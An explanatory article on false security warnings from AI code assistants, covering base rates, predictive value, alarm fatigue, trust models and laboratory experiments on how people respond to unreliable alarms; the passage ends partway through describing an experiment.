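# False security warnings from AI assistants and their effect on users' vigilance and trust

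## What counts as an unfounded warning, and what it can damage

AI assistants now review code, screen messages and search computer systems for signs of attack, and they warn users when something looks dangerous. Some of these warnings describe threats that do not exist. Checking a false warning takes time and may change how the user responds to the next one.

Unfounded warnings come up in everyday work with coding assistants. Suppose a developer changes the page where customers of a web shop search their orders. The assistant reviews the change and reports an SQL injection flaw, meaning a place where text typed by an outsider can enter a database command and run as part of it. The developer drops other work and traces the search text from the web form to the database. After half an hour, the developer finds that the flaw doesn't exist, because the text never becomes part of the command.

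The developer had good reason to look. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a page that lists a user's own items by pasting the item's name into a database command. An attacker who adds a quotation mark and a condition that is always true gets back everyone's items. The usual fix is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately. The web shop's code already did this, but the assistant had not taken that into account.

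The false warning took half an hour of the developer's time, and it may also make them take later warnings less seriously. If it does, they may dismiss the assistant's report of a real flaw. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) takes the common view that missed vulnerabilities can cause severe damage, "whereas false alarms only incur additional review cost". That is right if the developer takes the next warning as seriously as they took this one.

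### Four outcomes

When an assistant checks something for a threat, the threat is either there or not, and the assistant either warns or stays silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) sorts the output of automatic alarms in the same way, using signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how observers tell signals from noise.

| | Real threat | No threat |
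|---|---|---|
| **Assistant warns** | True warning | False (unfounded) warning |
| **Assistant is silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

This table gives three measures. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that involve a real threat. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning. Predictive value, which many studies call positive predictive value (PPV) or precision, is the share of warnings that are true. Of the three, predictive value is the one developers learn from experience, because checking a warning shows them whether it was true. If real threats are rare, predictive value can be low even when the false-alarm rate is low.

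Some researchers use "false-alarm rate" for the share of warnings that are false, which is one minus the predictive value. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, puts the national false alarm rate for tornado warnings in 2003 at 0.76 and explains that only one warning in four came true. The share of tornado-free occasions on which forecasters issued a warning is a different measure, and it could have been tiny. The paper's 2009 corrigendum is titled *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*, "ratio" being the forecasters' term for the share of warnings that are false.

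### Three kinds of bad warning

A warning can describe a flaw that doesn't exist, as the web shop's did. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a more elaborate case from a month of hunting for software defects with AI agents. The agents reported a weakness in the encryption library OpenSSL that would let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software reacts to malformed ones. Ten agents assigned to review the finding unanimously confirmed it. Then another instance compiled the library and ran three tests, and the library returned identical values in cases that the attack needed to tell apart.

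A warning can also be mistaken about context. Suppose the shop's code did paste text into the command, but the text came from a fixed list inside the program. The bug would be real, but no attacker could reach it. Such warnings are harder to judge, because the claim that no attacker can reach the bug may itself be wrong. Agarwal describes an overflow bug in the colour-management library lcms2 that the agents unanimously dismissed because they thought triggering it took at least 174 megabytes of data, more than anyone could plausibly deliver. Another agent later found a trigger of 4.8 kilobytes, and the bug went into the public register of vulnerabilities.

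A warning can also be correct but needless. For example, the assistant might point out a weakness in an old administration page every time someone changes the page, even though the team knows about the weakness and will remove the page next week. This is a nuisance warning. Hospital studies call such alerts non-actionable. Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems and sort alerts from its detection tools, usually call them benign triggers.

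Invented warnings and warnings mistaken about context are both unfounded, because no real threat exists in either case. A cautious warning about a nonexistent flaw is as unfounded as an alarming one. Nuisance warnings also take up attention, but they are not unfounded, and they don't fit clearly into any cell of the table. For the same tool and the same warnings, a study that counts nuisance warnings as false will report a lower predictive value than one that counts them as true. This often complicates comparisons between fields.

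### Compliance, reliance and trust

Dixon and colleagues, following earlier work by Meyer, distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting on a warning, as the developer did by stopping to check. Reliance means assuming that all is well when there is no warning, as the developer would do by merging the next change unread because the assistant had raised nothing. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance in which people ignore true warnings, or respond to them late, because earlier ones were false.

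An ideally rational user would trust warnings less after false warnings and trust silence less after misses. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, however, false alarms weakened both participants' compliance with warnings and their reliance on silence, while misses weakened only reliance. Weaker reliance may not always be harmful. A developer who no longer takes the assistant's silence as a sign that code is safe will read more of it themselves, which takes time but may catch something the assistant missed.

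Trust is different from either behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Attitudes influence behaviour, but so do workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill. A developer who distrusts the assistant may still check every warning because company rules require it, while one who trusts it may skip a warning because a release is due. Researchers therefore cannot infer a loss of trust just because people check a smaller share of warnings, or conclude from a poor score on a trust questionnaire that anyone has stopped checking.

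*Trust Us*, a paper on the definitions of trust that AI researchers cite most, compares Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude with an older definition of trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. In the paper's account, people weigh the attitude against perceived risk before they form the intention. This seems important for security warnings, because the perceived risk of ignoring one can be high enough that people keep checking warnings from a source they barely believe.

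Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, while the narrower sense above covers only dependence on the absence of a warning. They also call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. An assistant's own statements are calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the flaws it reports with 80% confidence are real.

### Habituation, lost trust and exhaustion

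Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to warnings after long exposure to many false or needless ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) call the concept "poorly defined" in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, and it still is. A recent review of alerts in hospital prescribing, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, treats alert fatigue as one "unified construct" that includes both overriding alerts and drifting from careful to quick judgement. But at least three different causes can lead someone to ignore a warning.

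Habituation is the automatic decline of attention to a repeated stimulus. The standard definition, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes declines caused by fatigue of the senses or muscles. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that the brain forms a model of a warning when it first sees one, unconsciously compares later warnings with that model, and pays less attention to those that match. True warnings should therefore have the same effect as false ones if they keep appearing in the same box with the same opening words. The signs of habituation are that attention drops with repetition, partly recovers after a day without warnings, and drops more slowly when the warning keeps changing its appearance. Asking people about it is little use because, as Vance and colleagues point out, they may not know it is happening.

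In a reasoned loss of trust, by contrast, the developer reads the warning, remembers that the last several SQL injection reports were false, and postpones checking this one or only glances at it. They could explain that decision to a colleague. A weekend away or a new colour scheme would not restore their trust, but a run of correct reports probably would. They may distrust injection reports but still act on the assistant's warnings about leaked passwords. Their distrust may be sensible if most of the warnings are false.

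A developer exhausted by a long day and a full queue of comments skips good and bad warnings alike, including ones from tools and colleagues they trust. Shortening the queue should restore the response even if the share of true warnings stays the same. Distrust can also occur without exhaustion. One clinician in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not get effective alerts from the record system and so did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

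Habituation and a reasoned loss of trust need different remedies. Varying a warning's appearance counters habituation, but if users have good reason to distrust the warnings, it would mostly draw their attention to more false ones. Ancker and colleagues similarly suggest retiring or redesigning old alerts if the problem is desensitization, and reducing uninformative alerts and workload if it is cognitive overload. Their records from 112 clinicians fitted overload better. But their overload hypothesis covers both exhaustion and distrust, since clinicians spend effort dismissing repeated alerts and also learn that such alerts rarely contain anything new. Data on overrides alone will often not show why people dismiss warnings.

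### Why an AI assistant may differ from an alarm

Much of the evidence on false warnings comes from sirens, bedside monitors and pop-up boxes. It may not apply unchanged to AI assistants for several reasons, some of which suggest stronger effects and others weaker ones.

Unlike an alarm, an AI assistant gives reasons for its warnings in fluent prose. This could protect trust, because a reader who can follow the reasoning can judge each warning on its merits instead of by the assistant's record. It could also make each false warning take more time to dismiss, since a plausible paragraph is harder to refute quickly than a beep. Feedback is slower too. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, each trial lasted thirty seconds, and then the screen flashed green or red to show whether the participant had been right. A code review provides no such signal, so a developer who rewrites a safe query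 in response to a warning may never learn that the warning was unfounded. The developer then has no reason to trust the assistant less, even if less trust would be justified.

Validity information is evidence that lets the recipient check whether a particular warning is true. In a control room, it might be the gauge behind the alarm, which exists whether or not the alarm is right. An AI assistant can write the evidence for its own warning, such as a line number, a description of an attack, or even a program that appears to carry out the attack, and any of these can be wrong. Agarwal reports a test program meant to show that the cryptographic library wolfSSL leaked secret data, but the program had actually detected its own calculation. Someone who saw it succeed would have had good reason to believe the warning.

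The developer can ask the assistant whether it is sure. It may withdraw the claim, which might save the developer half an hour, or defend it with further argument. A defence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same system can repeat the same mistake. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, three agents independently read the same specification and made the same byte-order error.

An assistant's silence is also harder to interpret than an alarm's. A working smoke detector is quiet because it has measured the air and found little smoke, but an assistant may be silent because it found nothing or because it was unsure and didn't mention it. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a language model may silently approve. Findings about reliance on alarms assume that silence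 has a clearer meaning than it does here.

A false injection report may also lower a developer's trust in the assistant's other work, such as writing tests, explaining error messages and drafting email. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust attaches to a particular function rather than the whole system. Some evidence suggests that it is low for AI assistants, meaning that trust in one function carries over to others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher after one task began the next with expectations roughly 3 to 4 points higher, even when the tasks were unrelated. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) also found that people generalized across tasks, and that their resulting expectations could be wrong. For example, a correct answer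 to an economics problem raised their expectations for a basic arithmetic question that the model then failed.

If good impressions spread like this, bad ones may too, and a few unfounded security warnings could make the developer slower to accept the assistant's tests or explanations. The 2026 study suggests that errors in one domain may undermine trust in features that work well. Neither study used security warnings, so how far distrust would spread from them is unknown.

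## Why most warnings can be false, and when ignoring them is reasonable

When flaws are rare, an assistant can judge most code correctly and still give mostly false warnings. Nearly all the code is sound, so wrongly flagging even a small share of it can produce more warnings than correctly flagging every flawed piece.

### Predictive value and the base rate

Suppose the developers of the web shop make 1,000 code changes in a year, and 10 of them contain a security flaw. The assistant warns about 9 of the 10, so its hit rate, the share of real threats that set off a warning, is 90%. It also warns about 5% of the 990 changes without a flaw, which makes about 50 false warnings. The developers get about 59 warnings, 9 of them true, so the predictive value is about 15%.

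Bayes' rule gives the predictive value for any such case. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all changes that get a true warning, and the denominator is the share that get any warning. For the web shop, the fraction is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154.

Even if the assistant caught all 10 flaws, the predictive value would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 5 false warnings beside the 9 true ones, raising the predictive value to about 64%. For at least half the warnings to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.9%.

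In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that monitors computer systems for attacks. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every attack, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms.

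The base-rate fallacy is the habit of leaving the base rate out of such judgements. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which he says surprised him too.

Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that detectors have not improved enough since then to escape the problem. Most of the machine-learning detectors he discusses still flagged about 1 in 100 harmless items, with rare exceptions flagging 1 in 1,000. He calculated that a false-alarm rate of 0.37% on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would produce over 440,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the organisation would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The number is so high partly because Erbacher counts each packet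 of data separately, and he grants that the problem is smaller if the detector judges whole connections.

Published test results look better than they should for the same reason. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that 90% of the warnings from its authors' own model were correct and that the model flagged 9.7% of sound code. The model's other scores imply that it caught about 84% of the flaws and that about half the code in the test was flawed. If it kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate at the web shop, where 1% of changes are flawed, about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

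### Where to set the threshold

Signal detection theory explains what designers give up when they make their tools raise fewer false alarms. Suppose the assistant gives each code change a suspicion score and warns if the score passes a threshold. Flawed changes tend to score higher than sound ones, but the scores overlap because some safe code looks dangerous and vice versa. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of flawed and sound changes, measured in standard deviations. It depends on how good the detector is. Designers choose the threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but lets more flawed changes through without a warning.

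If the scores of flawed and sound changes follow normal curves of equal width, the web shop's assistant has a d′ of about 2.9. With that sensitivity, three possible thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Flaws caught, of 10 | False warnings, of 990 sound changes | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | about 271 | 3.5% |
| Middle | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| High | 6.4 | about 5 | 56% |

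Raising the threshold alone therefore can't cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and still catch 9 flaws. That would take a better detector, with a d′ of about 3.9, perhaps one that reads more of the surrounding code before evaluating a change. At the other extreme, a tool can catch every flaw by flagging everything. Axelsson gives the example of classifying everything with a large red nose as a clown, which identifies all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer.

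The best threshold for warning depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a designer thinks missing a flaw is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the assistant should warn whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Most of its warnings may well be false, and the designer accepts this by setting the threshold so low.

Pellew and Raza (2026) defend a choice of this kind in *RealVuln*. They compare security scanners by a score that gives recall (the hit rate) nine times the weight of precision (the predictive value), because an attacker needs only one undetected flaw. By this score, a scanner that finds 90% of flaws with a precision of 30% gets 75 points out of 100, and one that finds 40% with a precision of 90% gets 42. Pellew and Raza sell the scanner that came first by this score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, beat it when they weighted recall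 and precision equally.

They assume that somebody acts on the warnings. They mention industry experience that developers stop trusting tools whose false positive rates exceed roughly 30%, but treat this only as a usability concern. It seems to be a security concern too. If developers act on every warning from the precise scanner but on fewer than 44% of those from the noisy one, the precise scanner will lead them to fix more flaws, even though it finds fewer than half as many. This assumes that they are equally likely to skip true and false warnings. The best threshold for a tool on its own may therefore be too low once users' responses are taken into account.

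*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* makes the opposite choice, giving up some recall for precision because someone has to review each false positive by hand. Which choice is better depends on how much harm a miss would do and how users respond to false warnings. A benchmark of scanners doesn't measure either.

### When a warning is worth checking

A developer who gets a warning has a simpler decision to make. Checking is worthwhile if

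predictive value × avoidable loss > cost of the check

The avoidable loss is the part of the damage that checking now would prevent. If a later test would catch the flaw anyway, the avoidable loss may be small even though the flaw is serious.

Suppose a warning has a predictive value of 15% and takes 30 minutes to check. If the flaw would cause 40 hours of work, checking saves 6 hours on average and is clearly worthwhile. If it would cause only 2 hours of work, checking saves 18 minutes on average, which is less than the check takes, so the developer does better to ignore the warning. The break-even point is a flaw that would cause about 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. For a breach that would cause 1,000 hours of work, a predictive value of 1 in 1,000 would be enough to justify checking. So the fact that most warnings are false is not by itself a good reason to ignore them.

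Ignoring a warning is also less reasonable when the developer can check it quickly. If two minutes spent seeing whether the code uses parameterized queries can rule out most false injection reports, even the warning about a 2-hour loss is worth that check.

For warnings that seem alike, the rule leads to checking all of them or none. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call this extreme responding and contrast it with probability matching, in which the share of alarms people answer roughly equals the share they believe to be true. People can lose more time by matching than by checking every warning. With 40-hour losses, the web shop's developers would spend about 29 hours checking all 59 warnings and avoid 360 hours of damage. If they checked a random 15%, they would spend under 5 hours but avoid only about 55 hours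 of damage. Checking only some warnings makes sense if the developer can tell which are more likely to be true.

### Herley's defence of users who ignore advice

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) used similar reasoning to defend ordinary computer users. Security experts often called users lazy for choosing weak passwords and clicking through warnings. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, replied that users were rational to reject security advice because the burden of following it outweighed the benefit.

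Herley asks readers to consider an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes 10 hours of each victim's time. The average loss is 6 minutes per user per year, so advice that prevents the attack completely is worth following only if it takes less than about one second a day. For phishing, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. At 10 hours per victim, the average loss is 2.2 minutes per user per year. If users spent a minute a day studying web addresses to avoid phishing sites, they would each lose 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing itself.

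Herley's harshest example is the browser warning about a site's certificate, the digital document used to verify the site's identity. Users saw these warnings when a legitimate site had let its certificate expire or set it up wrongly. Most phishing sites had no certificate, so they did not trigger the warnings. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm, and he concluded that practically all of them were false. With a predictive value near zero, no realistic loss from an attack would justify checking a warning.

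One weakness of this example is that the warnings may have deterred attackers. Herley writes that attackers preferred to go without a certificate rather than risk the warning. If so, the warnings were nearly always false partly because attackers avoided them. If everyone ignored the warnings, attackers would have less reason to avoid them, so a base rate measured while people still heed warnings may not hold after they stop. Attackers can also exploit how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson mentions a trick long known in security, which is to try to get past an ordinary alarm while the facility is operating normally, because the staff are then more used to false alarms and more likely to be lax.

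Another reply is that someone else may bear the loss. Herley himself argues that users gained little from avoiding fraud because banks reimbursed nearly all of it. American rules limited even a careless customer's liability for unauthorized transfers to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. A customer could then reasonably ignore a warning and leave the bank to pay.

This reply does not justify the advice about phishing. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, whoever bore them, and the cost of users spending a minute a day reading web addresses at $15.9 billion. Even with a large error in either figure, following the advice would cost more than it saved, unless phishing's indirect damage to banks and to confidence in online shopping was enormous.

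The reply is stronger for the web shop. Suppose a flaw would take the developer 2 hours to repair, and the shop and its customers another 38 hours to clean up. The developer expects a 30-minute check to save only 18 minutes of their own time, so they skip it. Counting everyone's time, the same check would save 6 hours on average. The developer has made no mistake about probability, so better information about the assistant's accuracy would not help. The shop would have to make checking part of the job and allow time for it.

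Herley's argument also applies less directly to an AI assistant than to general security advice. Advice to read every web address takes up everyone's time every day, whereas a warning about a particular change takes up time only when it appears, and it goes to someone who can act on it. Herley expected targeted advice to bring much more benefit for the effort it takes. How much an assistant's warnings improve on general advice will depend mainly on their predictive value.

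### Trust as a running estimate

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the predictive value. In practice, they have to estimate it from the warnings they have checked. A simple way to model this is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion with two numbers, here the counts of true and false warnings. The mean estimate is the number of true warnings divided by the total. This covers only one part of trust, the expectation that the next warning will be true.

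Suppose the developer starts at Beta(4,1), as if they had already seen four true warnings and one false one. The mean is 4/5, or 0.8. They then check 12 warnings and find 2 true and 10 false, about what a predictive value of 15% would produce. The estimate is now Beta(6,11), with a mean of 6/17, or about 0.35. It would take 38 true warnings in a row to bring the mean back to 0.8 (44/55).

The recovery is slow because we assume the developer gives old and new experience equal weight, so it can happen without resentment or irrationality. Equal weighting is reasonable if the assistant stays the same, but less reasonable if the vendor has replaced the underlying model, because the old experience was with a different tool. A developer who gave old warnings less weight would recover faster, but would also overreact more to a short run of bad luck.

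People may also give false warnings more weight than true ones. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a Beta model with separate weights for successes and failures to data from 39 people. The participants steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most of them, failures had the larger weight. If each false warning counted double, the developer's estimate after the same 12 warnings would be about 0.22, and it would take 78 true warnings to return to 0.8. Trust would also settle below the assistant's real record, at about 0.67 for an assistant whose warnings were true 80% of the time.

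Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured changes in trust directly. They asked 75 people which of two pictures they had seen before, with advice from an imperfect computer aid. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after correct advice and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong advice. The researchers read this as a stronger response to failure, but it does not prove that people weigh failures more. In a Beta model with equal weights, someone whose trust stands at 75 also loses three times as much from a failure as they gain from a success, because they already expected success. Guo and Yang's fitted weights are better evidence of unequal weighting, though they come from fewer people.

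In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, wrong advice reduced people's trust less when they still got the final answer right, and correct advice raised it more when their own first answer had been wrong. If this carries over to code review, developers' trust in an assistant would rise most when it found flaws they had overlooked. A false warning would reduce their trust less if they quickly recognized it as false than if it led them to break working code.

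The model does not fit everyone. Guo and Yang found some people whose trust swung widely and others whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. The model also assumes that people learn at once whether the machine was right, but with security warnings they often don't.

### How distrust can outlast its cause

A poor record of warnings can lead a developer to stop checking them, and the developer then no longer gets the evidence that would correct their estimate of how many are true. In the earlier example, a flaw would lose the developer 2 hours and a check takes 30 minutes, so checking is worthwhile only while they think at least a quarter of the warnings are true. At an estimate of 6/17, or about 0.35, they still check. After eight more false warnings, the estimate falls to 6/25, or 0.24, and they stop.

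Suppose the vendor improves the assistant, and its predictive value rises to 64%. Checking would now save the developer more than an hour per warning on average. But the developer no longer checks, so they don't find out which warnings are true, and their estimate stays at 24%. In the model, it could stay there forever. In real life, the developer may revise it after hearing from a colleague that the new version is better, or after suffering a breach that the assistant had warned about.

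In this example, a single true warning would raise the estimate to 7/26, or about 0.27, and make checking worthwhile again. So it can be worth checking a warning now and then, even when that check alone isn't expected to justify the effort. The team could also check a random sample of ignored warnings after each major update and publish how many were true, so that developers wouldn't each have to find out alone.

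Excessive distrust of an assistant's warnings should last longer than excessive trust in them, even among people who revise their beliefs sensibly. People who trust the assistant too much keep checking its warnings and soon find out that many are false, while those who trust it too little stop checking and learn nothing more about their accuracy.

### Meyer's prediction about warnings and silence

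To decide whether to trust the assistant's silence, a developer needs to know how likely a flaw is when there is no warning, which is a different question from how likely one is after a warning. Meyer analysed how people ought to respond in each case in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) summarises the result that compliance with warnings should depend only on the predictive value of warnings, and reliance on silence only on the share of silent cases in which there is no threat. False alarms should therefore lower only compliance, and misses should lower only reliance.

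The web shop example mostly supports this. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 5% cuts the predictive value of warnings from 64% to 15%, but the chance that an unflagged change contains a flaw stays at about 1 in 1,000. If the assistant instead catches only 5 of the 10 flaws, that chance rises fivefold. Missing more flaws also lowers the predictive value, because there are fewer true warnings. With 5 flaws caught and 50 false warnings, it falls from 15% to about 9%.

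Low base rates also make a lack of warnings seem more reassuring than it is. Axelsson noted that when attacks are very rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however many attacks the detector misses. A tool that never warned would be right about 99% of the web shop's changes. The developer therefore can't infer much about the tool's hit rate from a long period with no warnings and no incidents.

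Laboratory tests have often contradicted Meyer's prediction. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, for example, false alarms weakened reliance too. This response may still be rational. The prediction holds for someone who knows both values, and a developer rarely does, because a false warning can be discovered in half an hour while a miss may stay hidden for years. Developers who have seen the assistant misread safe code ten times may reasonably suspect that it also misreads dangerous code, and trust its silence less.

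## Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

In a laboratory, researchers can set an alarm's predictive value and the penalty for each mistake, then compare people's responses with the best response under those conditions. The alarms in the experiments described here were coloured lights, recorded voices, collision warnings and, in one case, lists of suspicious logins. None of the experiments used an AI assistant, but they still give some idea of when people stop acting on warnings, which depends heavily on whether people can check the warnings.

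### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students, who each managed the control room of a simulated chemical plant. The students had to order chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while also checking product quality. About six containers a minute passed a checkpoint, where a light turned green if the product seemed sound or red if it seemed faulty. The student then had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass.

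In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, which raised the predictive value of the red light from 0.1 to 0.9. After a practice round with feedback, the students saw a table showing how often each light would be right and wrong.

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. They earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the best policy was to answer every alarm if more than half were true, and none if fewer than half were. By the second block of 100 containers, they answered about 16% of alarms when the predictive value (the share of alarms that were true) was 0.1, and nearly all when it was 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.7 and above, 16 of the 21 students answered almost every alarm. At 0.5 and below, 16 of the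 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered them all.

Much of the apparent probability matching in the group averages came from combining students who ignored nearly every alarm with students who responded to many. A company that tracks how often its developers follow up an assistant's warnings could be misled in the same way. A figure of 40% could mean that every developer checks two warnings in five, or that some check all of them while others check none and so miss every real flaw the assistant reports to them.

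Students lost points by answering only some of the alarms. At a predictive value of 0.3, a student who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time. Students with a mixed strategy answered 47% of alarms on average, and a student who answered 47% at random would be right only about 51% of the time. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms and answered some as a compromise.

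Earlier experiments had found more matching. Manzey and colleagues summarise one by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in which alarms had predictive values of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Most people answered more alarms as the value rose, and only about 10% took the all-or-nothing approach. Whether people could check the alarms may explain some of the difference. In a later review by Bliss of his own experiments, up to 52% of people responded in an all-or-nothing way when they couldn't check alarms, but no more than 12% did when they could.

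People can also respond to unreliable alarms late instead of ignoring them. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were. If a developer puts off an injection warning until after the release, attackers may already be using the flaw by the time the developer looks.

### What changes when people can check

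In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could press a button to check whether a product was faulty. The check was always correct, but it took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't order chemicals. The researchers expected students to skip the check when 90% of alarms were false, because students could already be fairly sure that an alarm was false.

Checking was the most common response at every predictive value from 0.1 to 0.7. No student with a predictive value of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored more than 90% of alarms, and by the second block only two of these 32 students ignored more than half. With practice, these students ignored slightly fewer alarms, although most of their checks had shown that the alarm was false. As a result, students made better decisions with unreliable alarms than with reliable ones. They handled 98% of alarms correctly at a predictive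 value of 0.1, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9, where they often obeyed the alarm without checking.

Checking alarms left students less time to place orders. With predictive values of 0.5 or lower, they placed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. At 1.5 points an order, the difference was worth about 21 points. A rough calculation suggests that checking was still worthwhile at a predictive value of 0.3, where it gained students about 47 points over ignoring every alarm, before subtracting the points lost on orders. At 0.1 it gained only about 13, less than the 21 lost, so they would probably have scored more by ignoring the alarms.

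Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking. They point out that students were more willing to risk reworking a sound container than letting a faulty one through, although both errors lost the same number of points. Students often accepted a 10% chance of the first error when the predictive value was 0.9, but mostly refused a 10% chance of the second when it was 0.1.

The third experiment made checking harder by having 60 students inspect two readings instead of one, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but only three of them ignored more than 80% of alarms. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had a third job, replacing the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Students whose alarms had a predictive value of 0.1 ignored most of them, and 3 of those 12 students ignored more than 90%. At 0.3 and 0.5, checking was still the most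 common response, while at 0.7 students mostly obeyed the alarm without checking.

So being busier changed behaviour more than having to do a longer check. Developers may likewise check an assistant's warnings carefully in a quiet week and dismiss them just before a release. The fourth experiment also suggests that pressure makes people accept warnings from a fairly reliable source too readily, so a hurried developer might rewrite safe code because the assistant is usually right.

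Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier studies and found that as alarms' predictive value rose, people checked them less often and more often obeyed them without checking.

How dangerous a task sounds also affects how often people check. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students a blurred picture of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. A computer aid suggested an answer, and students could give up two points for a second look. The researchers told some students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same in both versions. Students whose aid gave many false alarms took the most second looks of any group in the cancer version and the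 fewest in the tissue version.

If this applies to code review, developers may check a reported "critical vulnerability" more readily than a "possible weakness", even if the assistant is wrong about both equally often. The experiment lasted only one session, though, so it can't show whether people keep responding to alarming labels after many have proved false.

### When looking does not settle the question

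Airport security screeners can look at an X-ray image of a bag and still fail to recognize a bomb, whereas a check in the simulated plant always gave the right answer. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 professional screeners on a simulated screening task in which software flagged possible explosives. The screeners complied less when the software's predictive value was lower. When it was 0.3 and the software flagged 20% of harmless bags, they ignored about half of the true alarms on hard-to-see targets.

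These were the cases in which the screeners most needed help. Good software added little when they could find the explosives well enough on their own, but helped a lot when they couldn't. In those harder cases, a poor record of alarms probably made it easier for screeners to look at the image, see nothing and conclude that the software was wrong again. Developers may likewise read code with a subtle flaw, fail to see the problem and dismiss the warning, as they rightly dismissed earlier ones.

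Being able to check the evidence behind an alarm therefore doesn't protect people from the cry-wolf effect if that evidence is hard to read. It may even make them feel justified in wrongly dismissing the alarm. This is a serious problem for AI assistants, which are most useful when they find flaws the developer would have missed.

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when the predictive value is below 0.5. Manzey and colleagues suggest requiring operators to respond to every alarm when nobody can check the alarms and a miss would have very serious consequences, as airlines already do for cockpit collision-avoidance warnings. They also mention alarms that indicate how likely the threat is. A software team could require developers who dismiss an injection warning to name the line that makes the code safe, so that a colleague could check it.

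### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance

An experiment by Dixon and colleagues is the best-known evidence against Meyer's prediction that false alarms lower only compliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials.

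The experiment had four groups of eight. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The last group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one, so its predictive value was 0.56.

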